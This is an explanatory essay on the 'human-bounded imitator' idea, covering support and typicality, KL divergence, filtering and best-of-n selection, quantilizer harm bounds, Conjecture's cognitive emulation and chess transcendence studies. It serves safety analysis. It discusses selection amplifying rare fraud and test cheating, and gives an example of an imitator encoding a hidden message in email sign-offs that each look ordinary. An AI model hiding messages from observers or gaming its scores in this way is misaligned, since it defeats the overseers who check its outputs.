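# Support and typicality as definitions of a human-bounded imitator

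## What does it mean to call an imitator human-bounded?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to copy recorded behaviour. Developers record what people see and what they do next, then adjust the system until it assigns high probability to the recorded actions in the recorded circumstances. A car can learn to steer this way from logs of human drivers. Large language models begin their training in much the same way, except that the circumstance is the preceding text and the action is the next word. The people whose behaviour the system copies are its *demonstrators*, and the trained system, which should act as they would in the same situation, is an *imitator*.

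An imitator copies people, so it can seem less alarming than a system that searches for any action that reaches a goal, and its developers may call it *human-bounded*. The phrase can mean that the system does only what some human might do or that it behaves as humans usually do, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. A perfect copy of its demonstrators has both properties. Training only on the best demonstrations preserves the first property but loses the second, because behaviour that was rare among people becomes usual for the system.

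### The basic quantities

Suppose a delivery driver finds a wallet on the pavement. Out of 1,000 drivers, 700 would hand it in, 200 would leave it where it lies, 99 would keep the cash, and one would use the cards and licence to impersonate the owner. (These figures are invented, as are those in later examples unless they come with a source or a date.) These proportions form the *human distribution*, which gives the probability that someone from a stated group would take each possible action in a given situation. Its *support* is the set of actions with probability above zero, here the four just listed. Reading the card's PIN off its chip with the naked eye has probability zero, so it lies outside the support.

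Now suppose that an imitator faces the same situation and acts at different rates.

| Action | Human distribution | Imitator | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the wallet in | 0.700 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Leave it | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Keep the cash | 0.099 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| Impersonate the owner | 0.001 | 0.30 | 300 |

An action's *density ratio* is its probability under the imitator divided by its probability under the human distribution. An action is *typical* if this ratio is close to 1, meaning it occurs about as often under the imitator as under the human distribution. In this example, keeping the cash is typical, but impersonating the owner is not.

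*KL divergence* condenses the whole table into one number. It is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of its density ratio to another. With Q for the imitator and P for the human distribution, the formula is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(a) × ln[Q(a) / P(a)],

where the sum runs over all actions a. Impersonation contributes 0.30 × ln 300, or about 1.71, and the other three actions together contribute about −0.24, so the divergence is about 1.47. A perfect copy would score zero. An imitator that ever took an action outside the human support would score infinity, because the formula would then divide by zero. The order of the two distributions matters: averaging under the human distribution instead gives only 0.37, since people hardly ever take the action on which the two differ most.

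A *tail* is the rare, extreme part of a distribution along some stated measure. The one driver in 1,000 who would steal an identity makes up the bottom 0.1 per cent of drivers ranked by honesty, but may be in the middle when they are ranked by driving skill. The phrase "the tail of human behaviour" therefore means very little without a stated measure.

### The two readings

Under the *support reading*, an imitator is human-bounded if, in every situation, it gives nonzero probability only to actions that have nonzero probability under the human distribution. This reading doesn't restrict how often the imitator takes those actions.

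The *typicality reading* requires that, in every situation, the imitator take each action with about the same probability that the human distribution assigns it. "About" needs a tolerance, such as requiring every density ratio to lie between one half and two. With that tolerance, the imitator in the table satisfies the support reading but fails the typicality reading because of a single action.

Whether typicality includes support depends on how the tolerance is defined. If it limits the ratio of the system's probability for an action to the human probability, the system can never take an action that people never take, so typicality is the stricter definition. A limit on the total difference in probability still allows such actions. A system could match human rates 99.99 per cent of the time, do something no person would ever do in the remaining 0.01 per cent, and still count as very close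 to human. A developer who promises usual human behaviour has therefore not promised to stay within the support unless they also specify a measure of closeness that rules out such actions.

Sprinting shows how support can hold without typicality. In Berlin in 2009, Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, a world record. Imagine a runner who records 9.58 in every race. A human has run that time, so each result satisfies the support reading. Suppose, generously, that Bolt at his peak had a one in 20 chance of repeating it. The imaginary runner's density ratio is then 20 relative to Bolt and far larger relative to the general population. Bolt's chance of running 9.58 ten times in a row would have been about one in ten trillion, so observers would suspect the clock or the runner well before the tenth race.

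The support reading has the same problem when applied to the whole series of races instead of single races. The *trajectory* (the whole series of actions and observations) has a probability of one in ten trillion, which is more than zero, so it still lies within the support. The support reading excludes only what has zero probability, and almost everything people would find suspicious about this runner has a probability above zero.

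### What "typical" does and does not mean

In ordinary speech, "typical" can mean the most likely act, the average act, or the kind of act one gets by sampling from the distribution. These can be very different.

Suppose a maintenance worker does 100 jobs and, independently on each, works carefully with probability 0.9 and cuts a corner with probability 0.1. The single most likely record is 100 careful jobs, because care is more likely on every job. Yet only about one such worker in 38,000 would have that record. These workers cut ten corners on average, and about 94 per cent of them cut between five and fifteen. Information theorists call a group of records like this, which holds nearly all the probability, the *typical set*, and the most likely record lies outside it. An imitator that always takes the most probable action would therefore produce a spotless record that is rare among people,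 even though each of its actions is the one people most often take.

An imitator that learns the average of human actions can do something no human does. If half of all drivers steer left around a fallen branch and half steer right, the average steering angle points straight at the branch. An imitator that steers at that angle is not human-bounded under either the support reading or the typicality reading.

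Sampling is the sense that matters for the typicality reading. An imitator that draws its actions from the human distribution will act inside and outside the typical set about as often as people do. Even a perfectly typical imitator therefore impersonates the owner of one wallet in 1,000. Forbidding rare acts altogether would specify a different system, one that stays within common behaviour and so loses rare acts of generosity as well as theft.

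### Which humans?

Both readings need a reference group to mean anything. There are at least four candidates: one named person, the recorded demonstrators, all living people, and all possible people.

The support grows as the group of demonstrators grows. If Ana would never keep a stranger's money, that act lies outside her support. If 999 other demonstrators join her and one of them would keep the money, the act lies within the group's support. If the group is all living people, the support includes any act that at least one of more than eight billion people might do. If the group is all possible people, the support includes nearly anything a human body and mind could do, so the bound excludes little except feats beyond human ability.

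Typicality requires a weight for each member of the group as well as a list of members. For recorded demonstrators, the weights come from the recordings, so a person who supplies half the data accounts for half the distribution. How common a behavior is in the recordings may differ from how common it is among living people, most of whom never appear in the data. For all possible people, there is no obvious way to assign weights, so the support definition still applies loosely, but typicality is undefined until someone chooses the weights.

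A group distribution also doesn't show who does what. A theft rate of one in 1,000 could come from one person in 1,000 who always steals, or from 1,000 people who each steal once in 1,000 opportunities. If an imitator has two demonstrators, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies, and it picks between them with equal chance for each answer, its answers to ten questions will be all true or all false only once in 512 attempts on average. The rest of the time it will mix truth and lies, which neither demonstrator would do, even though each answer taken alone is true at the right rate. Treating the earlier answers as part of the situation fixes this, because the imitator then continues as the demonstrator it started as.

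### In what situation?

A definition of a human-bounded imitator must specify the situation people are in as carefully as which people it covers. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examines the simplest imitator of a single named person, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". But a person is never literally in an AI's position, so Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, with outputs in exactly the same format as the machine's. The user may have information that the machine lacks, and the imitator then has to predict the user's behaviour from its own sensor readings alone. Christiano also considers imitating a user who already has help from another AI. This changes the human distribution, because an assisted person can do things they could not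 do alone.

Even with group and situation settled, a machine may be unable to do what its demonstrator does. In Christiano's example, a person stacking blocks succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never succeeds slowly, so slow success lies outside the support, and any chance of it makes the KL divergence from the human distribution infinite. A robot that fails every time has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3, which makes it the closest imitation by this measure. It satisfies the support reading, with a density ratio of 20 on failure, while the slow success that the user wants violates it. Christiano concludes in the Arbital post that training an algorithm to imitate a person does not guarantee that it will do only what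 the person would, and that such a guarantee is not even desirable.

### Has done, would do, could do

"What some human might do" still leaves a choice among what some human *has done*, *would do*, and *could do*. The first is a matter of record. The second depends on how people are disposed to act in the situation at hand, and the third depends on what they are able to do, whatever they would choose.

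The human distribution consists of probabilities of acting, so its support is the set of acts that people would do with some chance above zero. The set of acts that people could do is much wider. A locksmith could burgle every house in the street, but perhaps no locksmith alive would do so, and perhaps none ever has. Defending a system on the ground that humans are capable of the same thing therefore appeals to the wider set. What people have done is also a poor substitute for what they would do. People have committed massacres, but it does not follow that any member of a given group would commit one in a given situation. Nor does the absence of an act from the record establish that its probability is zero. If an act never appears in 1,000 independent recordings, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard. New situations have no record at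 all, so a claim about what people would do in them cannot be checked against one.

A bound on *ability* limits what a system can bring about, while a bound on *conduct* limits what it does with the abilities it has. A mediocre chess player who moves a piece while the opponent looks away is well within human ability but behaves badly. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster with only legal moves exceeds human ability but behaves well. Evidence that a system is no stronger than a person is therefore not evidence that it is no worse behaved, or vice versa.

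The support reading formally concerns a system's actions. How far it also limits ability depends on what counts as one action. If an action is a single keystroke, a person might press any key at any moment, so even a text far beyond any human author consists entirely of keystrokes within the support. If an action is a whole finished document, the same text may lie outside the support. A claim that a system is human-bounded should therefore state the unit of action along with the group and the situation.

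### A design sold on being human-like

The London start-up Conjecture built its main safety programme on the idea of a human bound. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023) proposed "predictably boundable systems" as a simpler goal than fully aligned AI. The programme, CoEm for short, aimed to reproduce the logic of human thought processes using components that engineers could understand, so that a system would be good at chess for the same reasons that people are. It was not imitation learning in the strict sense. Conjecture hoped that understanding the components would let developers keep a system's capabilities within a human-like range and notice before it left that range.

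Most of what the proposal says about bounds concerns ability. It describes a human "capabilities regime" and ways to ensure that users do not leave it by accident, which suggests the support reading in its "could do" form. Other passages need something closer to typicality. Conjecture wanted systems to be "as safe as humans", for the same reasons that humans are safe. Its test was that CoEms should be able to replace the people in any scheme without breaking it or drastically altering its behaviour. A support bound cannot ensure that a system passes this test. A laboratory can cope with one researcher in 1,000 who forges data. If systems that forge data every day replaced the whole staff, the laboratory would no longer work, even though each act would still be one that some human would commit.

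The proposal also contains an unresolved tension about conduct. It treats emotions, values and desires as largely contingent features that designers could separate from human-like thinking, but a footnote includes emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints among those that laws and institutions take for granted. If people are tolerably safe partly because they fear punishment and care what their neighbours think, then a system that reasons like a human but lacks those motives has human ability without the usual reasons for human conduct. Conjecture did disclaim any view that humans are inherently aligned, arguing instead that people know roughly where human thinking works acceptably and how badly it tends to fail. That knowledge comes from experience of ordinary people in ordinary conditions, so it applies to a system only to the extent that the system behaves like them.

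The proposal does not specify a reference group, and its examples range from scientists to speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible. It gives no numerical threshold for a "drastic" change in behaviour, and it omits most technical detail, citing other companies' race to build more powerful AI. Another footnote weakens the bound itself, from a design that limits systems to one that lets the user limit them.

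A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described AI that emulates "trusted, human reasoning" and promised libraries of "human-level AI macros", with guarantees about what the system would do and why. "Trusted" narrows the group but leaves open who does the trusting and by what standard. It also implies that somebody picks the reasoning worth copying, which need not be common among people. The introduction ruled out swarms of autonomous agents, a limit on the number of agents that the February text had not stated.

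By the end of 2024, cognitive emulation had moved down Conjecture's list of planned work. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) put it last of five phases, although they reported having already done a fair amount of work on it. They invited readers to try Tactics, a platform for building AI applications, and CTAC, a programming language. The tasks they had in mind were anything one could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well. This is closer to a reference group than anything in the 2023 proposal, but it describes the work and doesn't limit the system that does it. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, Conjecture's co-founder and chief executive, announced that the company was winding down and moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI.

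## What do filtering and reweighting change, and what do they leave alone?

Developers usually want an imitator to act like the careful drivers or good programmers in the demonstrations rather than the average ones, so they score the demonstrations and favour those that score well. *Filtering* trains the imitator only on demonstrations that score above a threshold. *Reweighting* keeps every demonstration but makes the higher-scoring ones count for more.

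Filtering and reweighting are both standard practice. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes training a robot on high-quality demonstrations alone, and a variant that weights each recorded action by its "advantage", meaning how much better it is than the usual action in that situation. For language models, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats removing failed attempts from the training data as a kind of reweighting by score, and names three published methods (STaR, ReST and ReST-EM) that do this with text written by models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, can be close to filtered imitation. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that on pass-or-fail tasks, a basic reinforcement learning update can push a model in the same direction as imitating only the successful attempts, with the two updates differing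 only in size.

### Three formulas

Let P(a) be the human probability of an act a in a given situation, Q(a) its probability after selection, and s(a) its score.

A filter has a *kept fraction* q, the share of demonstrations that survives, such as 0.01 for the top one per cent. The kept acts had a total probability of q and now need a total of 1, so each rises by the same factor:

Q(a) = P(a) / q if a is kept, and 0 otherwise.

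*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies this rule to human demonstrations and calls it *quantilization*. An act that straddles the threshold gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 the rule leaves the human distribution unchanged, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring act that any demonstrator would take.

Exponential weighting keeps everything but favours high scores smoothly:

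Q(a) = P(a) × exp(βs(a)) / Z.

The number β sets how strongly the score counts, and Z, the average of exp(βs) over the human distribution, makes the probabilities add up to one. Exponential weighting is the exact solution to the problem of maximising the average score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes many methods for tuning language models as attempts to solve this problem.

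Best-of-n sampling works when the system is used and needs no further training. The developer draws n acts from the human distribution (in practice, from a model that imitates it), scores them all and returns the best. Let F(a) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner is a exactly when all n draws score no higher than a but not all of them score lower. If no two acts tie, this gives

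Q(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

Developers can also train a new imitator on the selected outputs, as Meta did with its Llama 2 models.

### Why selection cannot add an act

The filter and exponential weighting both multiply an act's human probability by a finite number: 1/q or zero for the filter, and exp(βs(a))/Z for exponential weighting. Best-of-n can return an act only if at least one of the n draws produced it, which has a probability of at most n × P(a). If P(a) is zero, Q(a) is therefore zero under all three rules. However hard a developer selects, the result stays inside the human support, provided that the starting point was a perfect copy of the human distribution. (Trained models never quite are.)

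A filter can remove acts from the support, because everything below the threshold gets probability zero. Exponential weighting never does, since the exponential of any score is positive. Best-of-n doesn't either, because all n draws might be the same poor act. But an act can stay in the support and still be extremely unlikely. When scores vary continuously, the density ratio under best-of-n is n × F(a)ⁿ⁻¹, a formula that Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) use in a simple example in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. With n = 100, an act at the human median has a density ratio of 100 × 0.5⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸, so nobody will ever see the system do it.

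### How far the probabilities can move

| Operation | Largest density ratio | KL divergence from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1/q | ln(1/q) |
| Best-of-n | at most n | at most ln n − (n−1)/n |
| Exponential weights | exp(β × highest score) / Z | β × average score after selection − ln Z |

The filter gives every act it keeps the same density ratio, 1/q, so the divergence, which is the average logarithm of that ratio, is ln(1/q). Keeping the top one per cent makes each surviving act 100 times as common and gives a divergence of 4.61.

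Under best-of-n, Q(a) is at most n × P(a), by the argument about the support. Many papers gave the exact divergence as ln n − (n−1)/n, until Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, the better output becomes almost certain, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is too high here because an act that half of people already take can at most double in frequency. The formula is accurate when every possible output has a probability far below 1/n², as is usual for long texts.

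Under exponential weighting, the highest-scoring act has the largest density ratio. That ratio depends on Z, and therefore on how many people score well, so a developer can't calculate it from the settings alone. If scores run from 0 to 1, the ratio stays below exp(β), but it may be far smaller. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) approximates exponential weighting by drawing n candidates and choosing one at random, with better odds for higher scores. If M is the largest density ratio minus one, the approximation loses at most a fraction M/(M + n) of the average score that exact weighting would reach. A developer who wants to make a rare act 1,000 times as common should therefore expect to need thousands of draws.

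### Ten frauds in 10,000

Suppose a company has 10,000 recordings of people preparing financial reports. Of these, 9,900 are ordinary, 90 are excellent and honest, and ten are fraudulent. The fraudulent reports show the best results, so they score highest. The company keeps the top one per cent, which consists of the ten fraudulent recordings and the 90 excellent ones. Fraud rises from 0.1 per cent of the data to 10 per cent. This is a hundredfold increase, the largest possible when a filter keeps one per cent of the data.

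The other two operations have much the same effect. The table compares them for best-of-100 and for exponential weights with β = 1. Ordinary reports score 5, excellent ones 9 and fraudulent ones 10.

| Kind of report | Among people | Top 1% filter | Best of 100 | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0% | 36.6% | 60.7% |
| Excellent and honest | 0.9% | 90% | 53.9% | 30.1% |
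| Fraudulent | 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 4.61 | 2.27 | 1.17 |

The exponentially weighted imitator still writes ordinary reports most of the time, and its divergence is about a quarter of the filtered imitator's, but it commits fraud almost as often. KL divergence is an average over all acts, so a change in how often one rare act occurs can have little effect on it. A developer who monitors only the divergence would see large gaps between the three systems, even though they commit fraud at nearly the same rate.

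Stronger selection makes the problem worse. A filter that keeps the top 0.5 per cent leaves 50 recordings, ten of them fraudulent, and one that keeps the top 0.1 per cent leaves only fraud. Doubling β to 2 raises the exponentially weighted fraud rate from 9 per cent to 44 per cent. Filtering and reweighting depend only on the score, so if the scorer could recognise fraud and ranked it last, the same one per cent filter would remove it entirely.

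A filter preserves the relative frequency of any two acts that it keeps, apart from any that straddle the threshold, so there is one fraud for every nine honest excellent reports before and after filtering. Best-of-n and exponential weighting preserve relative frequency only among acts with equal scores. In the table, they raise the proportion of fraud even within the top group, to about one fraud for every six honest excellent reports under best-of-100 and one for every three under exponential weighting. If an honest and a dishonest report earn the same score, none of the three operations can change their relative frequency.

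On pass-or-fail tasks, the pass rate may determine q, rather than the developer. If one attempt in 1,000 passes a test, keeping only the passes means q = 0.001, and every way of passing becomes 1,000 times as common, including cheating. Fewer attempts pass on harder tasks, so filtering moves behaviour further from what is typical.

### Whole trajectories and single steps

So far we have treated an act as a single choice, but most work consists of many choices in a row. The same filter has very different effects depending on whether the developer applies it to whole trajectories or to each step.

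The same mathematics applies to filtering whole trajectories. Each complete recording counts as one act, so no trajectory can become more than 1/q times as common, regardless of its length.

Carey tried this on recordings of people playing three simple video games, each with a flawed score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded it only for leaning forward. Imitating the top one per cent of those recordings gave substantially better hopping than imitating all of them, while milder filters made little difference. In the other two games, driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball, filtered imitation did somewhat worse than plain imitation. In all three, filtered imitation still did better than systems trained purely to maximise the flawed score. The pinball data held only 380 recordings, so the top one per cent left only about four games to learn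 from.

Filtering each step is another matter. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given everything that came before. The density ratio of a trajectory is therefore the product of the density ratios of its steps. If a filter allows a ratio of 1/q at each step, then over T steps it allows

(1/q)ᵀ.

Keeping the better half at each of 20 steps permits a ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million. To permit the same ratio by filtering whole trajectories, a developer would have to keep only one recording in a million. Even a mild filter compounds. Discarding only the worst tenth of the choices for each word of a 500-word essay permits a ratio of about 10²³. For the imaginary sprinter who repeats Usain Bolt's record in all ten races, q = 1/20 and T = 10, which gives the ratio of ten trillion calculated earlier.

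*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same kind of growth in a different setting, where training uses samples from one distribution and corrects for another with a separate weight at each step. The bound on this method's error grows as (1 + v) to the power of the length, where v measures how much the weight varies at a single step.

Per-step selection takes far less computation than selecting among whole sequences. Long sequences tend to have average scores close to the overall mean, so a developer who draws whole sequences needs a great many to find an unusually good one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses this in a simple model where the steps are independent and a sequence's score is the average of its steps' scores. Suppose each of 1,000 steps is equally likely to be good or bad, and the developer wants 60 per cent good steps. By the paper's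 bound, this takes hundreds of millions of whole sequences, while choosing the better of two candidates at each step gives 75 per cent. However, per-step selection requires running the scorer at every step, and the paper acknowledges that real language models satisfy neither of the model's assumptions.

With exponential weights, weighting whole trajectories gives exactly the same distribution as weighting each step if the steps are independent and a trajectory's score is the sum of its step scores. Either way, the density ratio compounds across steps. If each of 20 steps scores 0 or 1 with equal probability and β = 1, the largest density ratio is 1.46 for one step and about 2,000 for the whole trajectory. Scoring by the average instead of the sum would weaken the effect at each step as trajectories grew longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the analysis to sequences in which each step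 depends on the one before. They also show that best-of-n comes to resemble exponential weighting on very long sequences, but only if n grows exponentially with the length.

### How likely acts make an unlikely whole

A million-fold ratio can arise even when every step is one that half of people would take, partly because people have lapses. Someone with even odds of choosing from the better half on each of 20 independent occasions will do so all 20 times in about one in a million attempts. A filter that acts at every step removes all the lapses, so that outcome becomes certain. Each step is still ordinary, so an observer who checked them one at a time would find nothing to object to.

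A trajectory can also be atypical even when each act in it is typical and the acts occur at exactly human frequencies. Suppose an office worker ends half of all emails with "Kind regards" and half with "Best wishes", more or less at random. An imitator could use each phrase equally often but choose the order so that 1,000 emails spell out a coded message of 125 characters. Each sign-off is typical, and so is the overall rate of each phrase, but the chance that the worker would produce that sequence is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

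*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this problem by assumption. It extends quantilization to policies that make many decisions, using a standard model in which a system moves between a limited number of states. It assumes that the unknown harm is a penalty in the reward the system collects at each step, rather than allowing harm of any form. This can represent harm that builds up step by step, but not harm that lies only in the combination of steps, as with the coded message, unless the state records earlier steps.

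### Experts are good every time

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that a person's choices are independent, and they usually aren't. Someone who made 19 good decisions is far more likely than average to make a good twentieth, because the first 19 are evidence of skill.

Suppose one person in 100 is an expert who chooses from the better half of the options 95 per cent of the time, while everyone else does so about half the time. An expert makes 20 good choices in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. About one person in 280 therefore makes all 20, and nearly all of them are experts. An imitator that always chooses from the better half has a density ratio of about 280 on such a run. Multiplying the average frequency of each choice would give a ratio of about a million, so that method can make a consistently good performance look far less human than it is.

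The correction helps only if the standard stays fixed. If the filter compares each choice with those of people who have the same record so far, the standard rises along with the performance. After 15 good choices in a row, more than 99 per cent of the people still in the comparison are experts. The filter then keeps the better half of what experts do, then the better half of what the best of those experts do, and the ratio keeps doubling. Correlation among human acts determines whether a particular filter comes close to the ceiling of (1/q)ᵀ, but doesn't lower that ceiling.

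Dependence can also make a trajectory rarer than it would be under independence. For example, neither the truth-teller nor the liar would ever give a mixture of true and false answers.

### Skills from several people

Mixing demonstrators can therefore produce trajectories outside the human support without any selection. Suppose the job is to translate a Finnish laboratory report and then write a patent claim from it. Ana reads Finnish but cannot draft a patent, and Ben drafts patents but reads no Finnish. A good translation followed by a good claim has probability zero when either works alone, but an imitator that follows Ana for the translation and Ben for the claim can produce it.

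Suppose an imitator considers only the task in front of it and copies Ana or Ben with equal chance at each step. It completes the job properly a quarter of the time, or every time if a filter keeps only good work at each step. The combination of good acts is outside the support, even though each act is within it. The proof that selection cannot add anything still holds for whatever unit the human distribution describes, but here that unit is a single step without its history. An imitator that took the history into account would recognise Ana's translation and go on to write the poor claim that Ana would write.

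In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether an imitator can outperform everyone it learned from. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, drawing on a database of about a billion games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models received only lists of moves and results, without player ratings or the rules of chess.

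The researchers then varied the *temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. At temperature 1, the model samples moves at the rates it learned. Near zero, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most popular. In the usual form, temperature τ makes the probability of each act proportional to P(a)^(1/τ), where P(a) is the act's human probability. This is exponential weighting with log P(a) as the score, so more common acts score higher.

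At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score more than 90% against them. Zhang and colleagues explain the result as a majority vote, in which weak players make different mistakes but many find the good move. They also prove that if every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the answer to each question, sampling at temperature 1 cannot beat the best demonstrator, because the imitator's average score is the average of theirs.

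The improvement came largely from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions where a typical player might blunder. Small changes add up over a game, as they did in the maintenance worker's spotless record. If humans choose the most popular move half the time, an imitator that always chooses it for 38 moves produces that sequence with a density ratio of about 270 billion relative to human play. An imitator can therefore exceed its demonstrators' skill by choosing common acts more often, without favouring rare ones.

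The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players differ less from one another, so they share their remaining mistakes and the vote does not remove them. Moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation, but there are only three datasets and most middle-game positions occur only once. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

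Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways mixing could help. They invented a web of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts that were each given part of it, and trained language models on the experts' output. With 100 experts, each correct on a random 20 per cent of the facts and making independent errors on the rest, a model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to that of a single expert.

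Majority voting fails when non-experts share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a doctor answers 95 per cent of medical questions correctly and 35 per cent of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. Each averages 65 per cent across the two fields. If the doctor writes 90 per cent of the medical answers and the lawyer 90 per cent of the legal ones, an imitator that copies the data exactly, with no filter and no change of temperature, answers 89 per cent of the questions in each field correctly. This imitator is perfectly typical of the recorded answers but unlike either person. In the simulation, models came close to full accuracy even when each expert knew only one per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly within their own fields.

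In the hardest test, which matched Ana and Ben's job, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two linked facts held by different experts, so no expert could answer alone. The model got 34 per cent right when it had to answer directly, compared with 20 per cent for guessing from which names and relations appear together. It got more than 60 per cent right when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. Writing out that fact splits the question into two steps, and the model can take each step from an expert who knows it.

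## Which reading supports a claim of safety?

Selecting for high scores does no harm if the score measures everything the developer cares about. It can be dangerous when there is *hidden harm*, meaning harm that the score does not measure, such as the fraud in the financial reports. Developers can't use the score to filter out this harm. They may still know roughly how much of it people cause, because employers, customers and courts have long experience of people doing the same work. Anyone who calls an imitator safe because it is human-bounded is claiming that this experience also applies to the imitator.

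### A ceiling on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of act a, which may be zero but is never negative. As before, P is the human distribution and Q is the imitator's. Suppose that no act is more than k times as probable under the imitator as under the human distribution:

Q(a) ≤ k × P(a) for every act a.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality, because c(a) is never negative. Adding up over all acts then gives

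Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ k × Σ P(a) × c(a).

The left side is the imitator's expected hidden harm, and the right side is k times the human value. So if every density ratio is at most k, the imitator causes on average at most k times as much hidden harm as people do. This holds even if nobody knows what c is, so the same bound applies to theft, fraud and harms that nobody has thought of. It depends only on the imitator's probabilities, not on its motives or inner workings.

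If an act has a density ratio above k, and that act is the only harmful one, the imitator causes more than k times the human harm. A developer who wants a ceiling of k times the human harm to hold for every possible hidden harm must therefore cap every density ratio at k. A cap on KL divergence is not enough because it limits only an average.

The typicality reading, with a tolerance of one half to two, sets k at 2, so hidden harm can at most double. The support reading sets no k, because it guarantees only that each act's density ratio is finite, and an act that people take once in a billion times can have a ratio of a billion.

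### Why no strategy can promise more

The filter's largest density ratio is 1/q, so k = 1/q. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), derived this version of the ceiling in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, puts the ceiling at ten times the base distribution's expected cost for a system that picks at random from the top 10 per cent of actions, and at 100 times for the top one per cent. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

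Taylor also proved that no strategy can have a better guarantee than its largest density ratio. The proof uses the worst case, in which all the hidden harm comes from the act whose probability the strategy has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is 100, the strategy causes exactly 100 times as much harm as the human would, however small its other ratios are.

Among all strategies that keep every ratio at or below 1/q, the filter earns the highest average score. A developer maximises the average score under this cap by giving the best act as much probability as the cap permits, P(a)/q, then doing the same for the next best act, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This procedure produces the filter. Best-of-100 has the same cap as a top one per cent filter, but in the financial reports example its average score is about 7.6, against 9.1 for the filter.

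Some designs that include imitation still put no useful limit on the possible harm. Carey points to algorithms that add up two goals, scoring well and acting like the demonstrators, and choose the single act with the highest total. If people take that act one time in a million, its density ratio is a million. If acts vary continuously, as steering angles do, any exact angle has probability zero under the human distribution, and the possible harm has no limit.

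### From once in a million to every time

Suppose people cause some hidden harm once in a million episodes, where an episode is one complete piece of work. The table gives the highest rate that each kind of bound permits.

| Bound on the imitator | k | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact human rates | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Every ratio between one half and two | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
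| Top 10% filter | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1% filter | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Support only | none | every episode |

These rates are maximums, and a filter reaches its maximum only if every harmful episode scores well enough to pass. If harmful episodes score no better or worse than the rest, the rate stays at one in a million, and if they all score too low to pass, it falls to zero. The developer doesn't know which case applies, because they can't see which episodes are harmful.

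A ceiling of 100 times the human level may be perfectly acceptable for spilt coffee and intolerable for poisoned patients. Carey's version of Taylor's theorem puts the benefit and the risk into one formula. Let h be the average hidden cost of the human demonstrations, in the same units as the score. If hidden effects are never beneficial, then

guaranteed performance = average score after filtering − h/q.

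Suppose the demonstrations score 5 on average, and filters that keep the top 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent raise the average to 8, 9 and 9.5. If h is 0.01, the guaranteed score is 4.99 for plain imitation and 7.9, 8.0 and −0.5 for the three filters. If h is 0.05, the top 10 per cent filter has the highest guaranteed score, 7.5, while the top 1 per cent filter guarantees 4. Each stricter filter adds less to the average score but multiplies the possible harm by ten.

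The calculation needs a value for h, and small values are hard to establish. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that people cause a harm in no more than one in a million episodes takes about three million recordings in which it never occurs. With only 1,000 such recordings, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, and a filter that keeps the top one per cent could raise that to 30 per cent. These limits also assume that someone checking the recordings would recognise the harm.

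The ceiling also applies per episode. At the same rate of harm, a system that handles 100 times as many episodes as the people it replaces could cause 100 times as much harm, on top of anything the filter adds.

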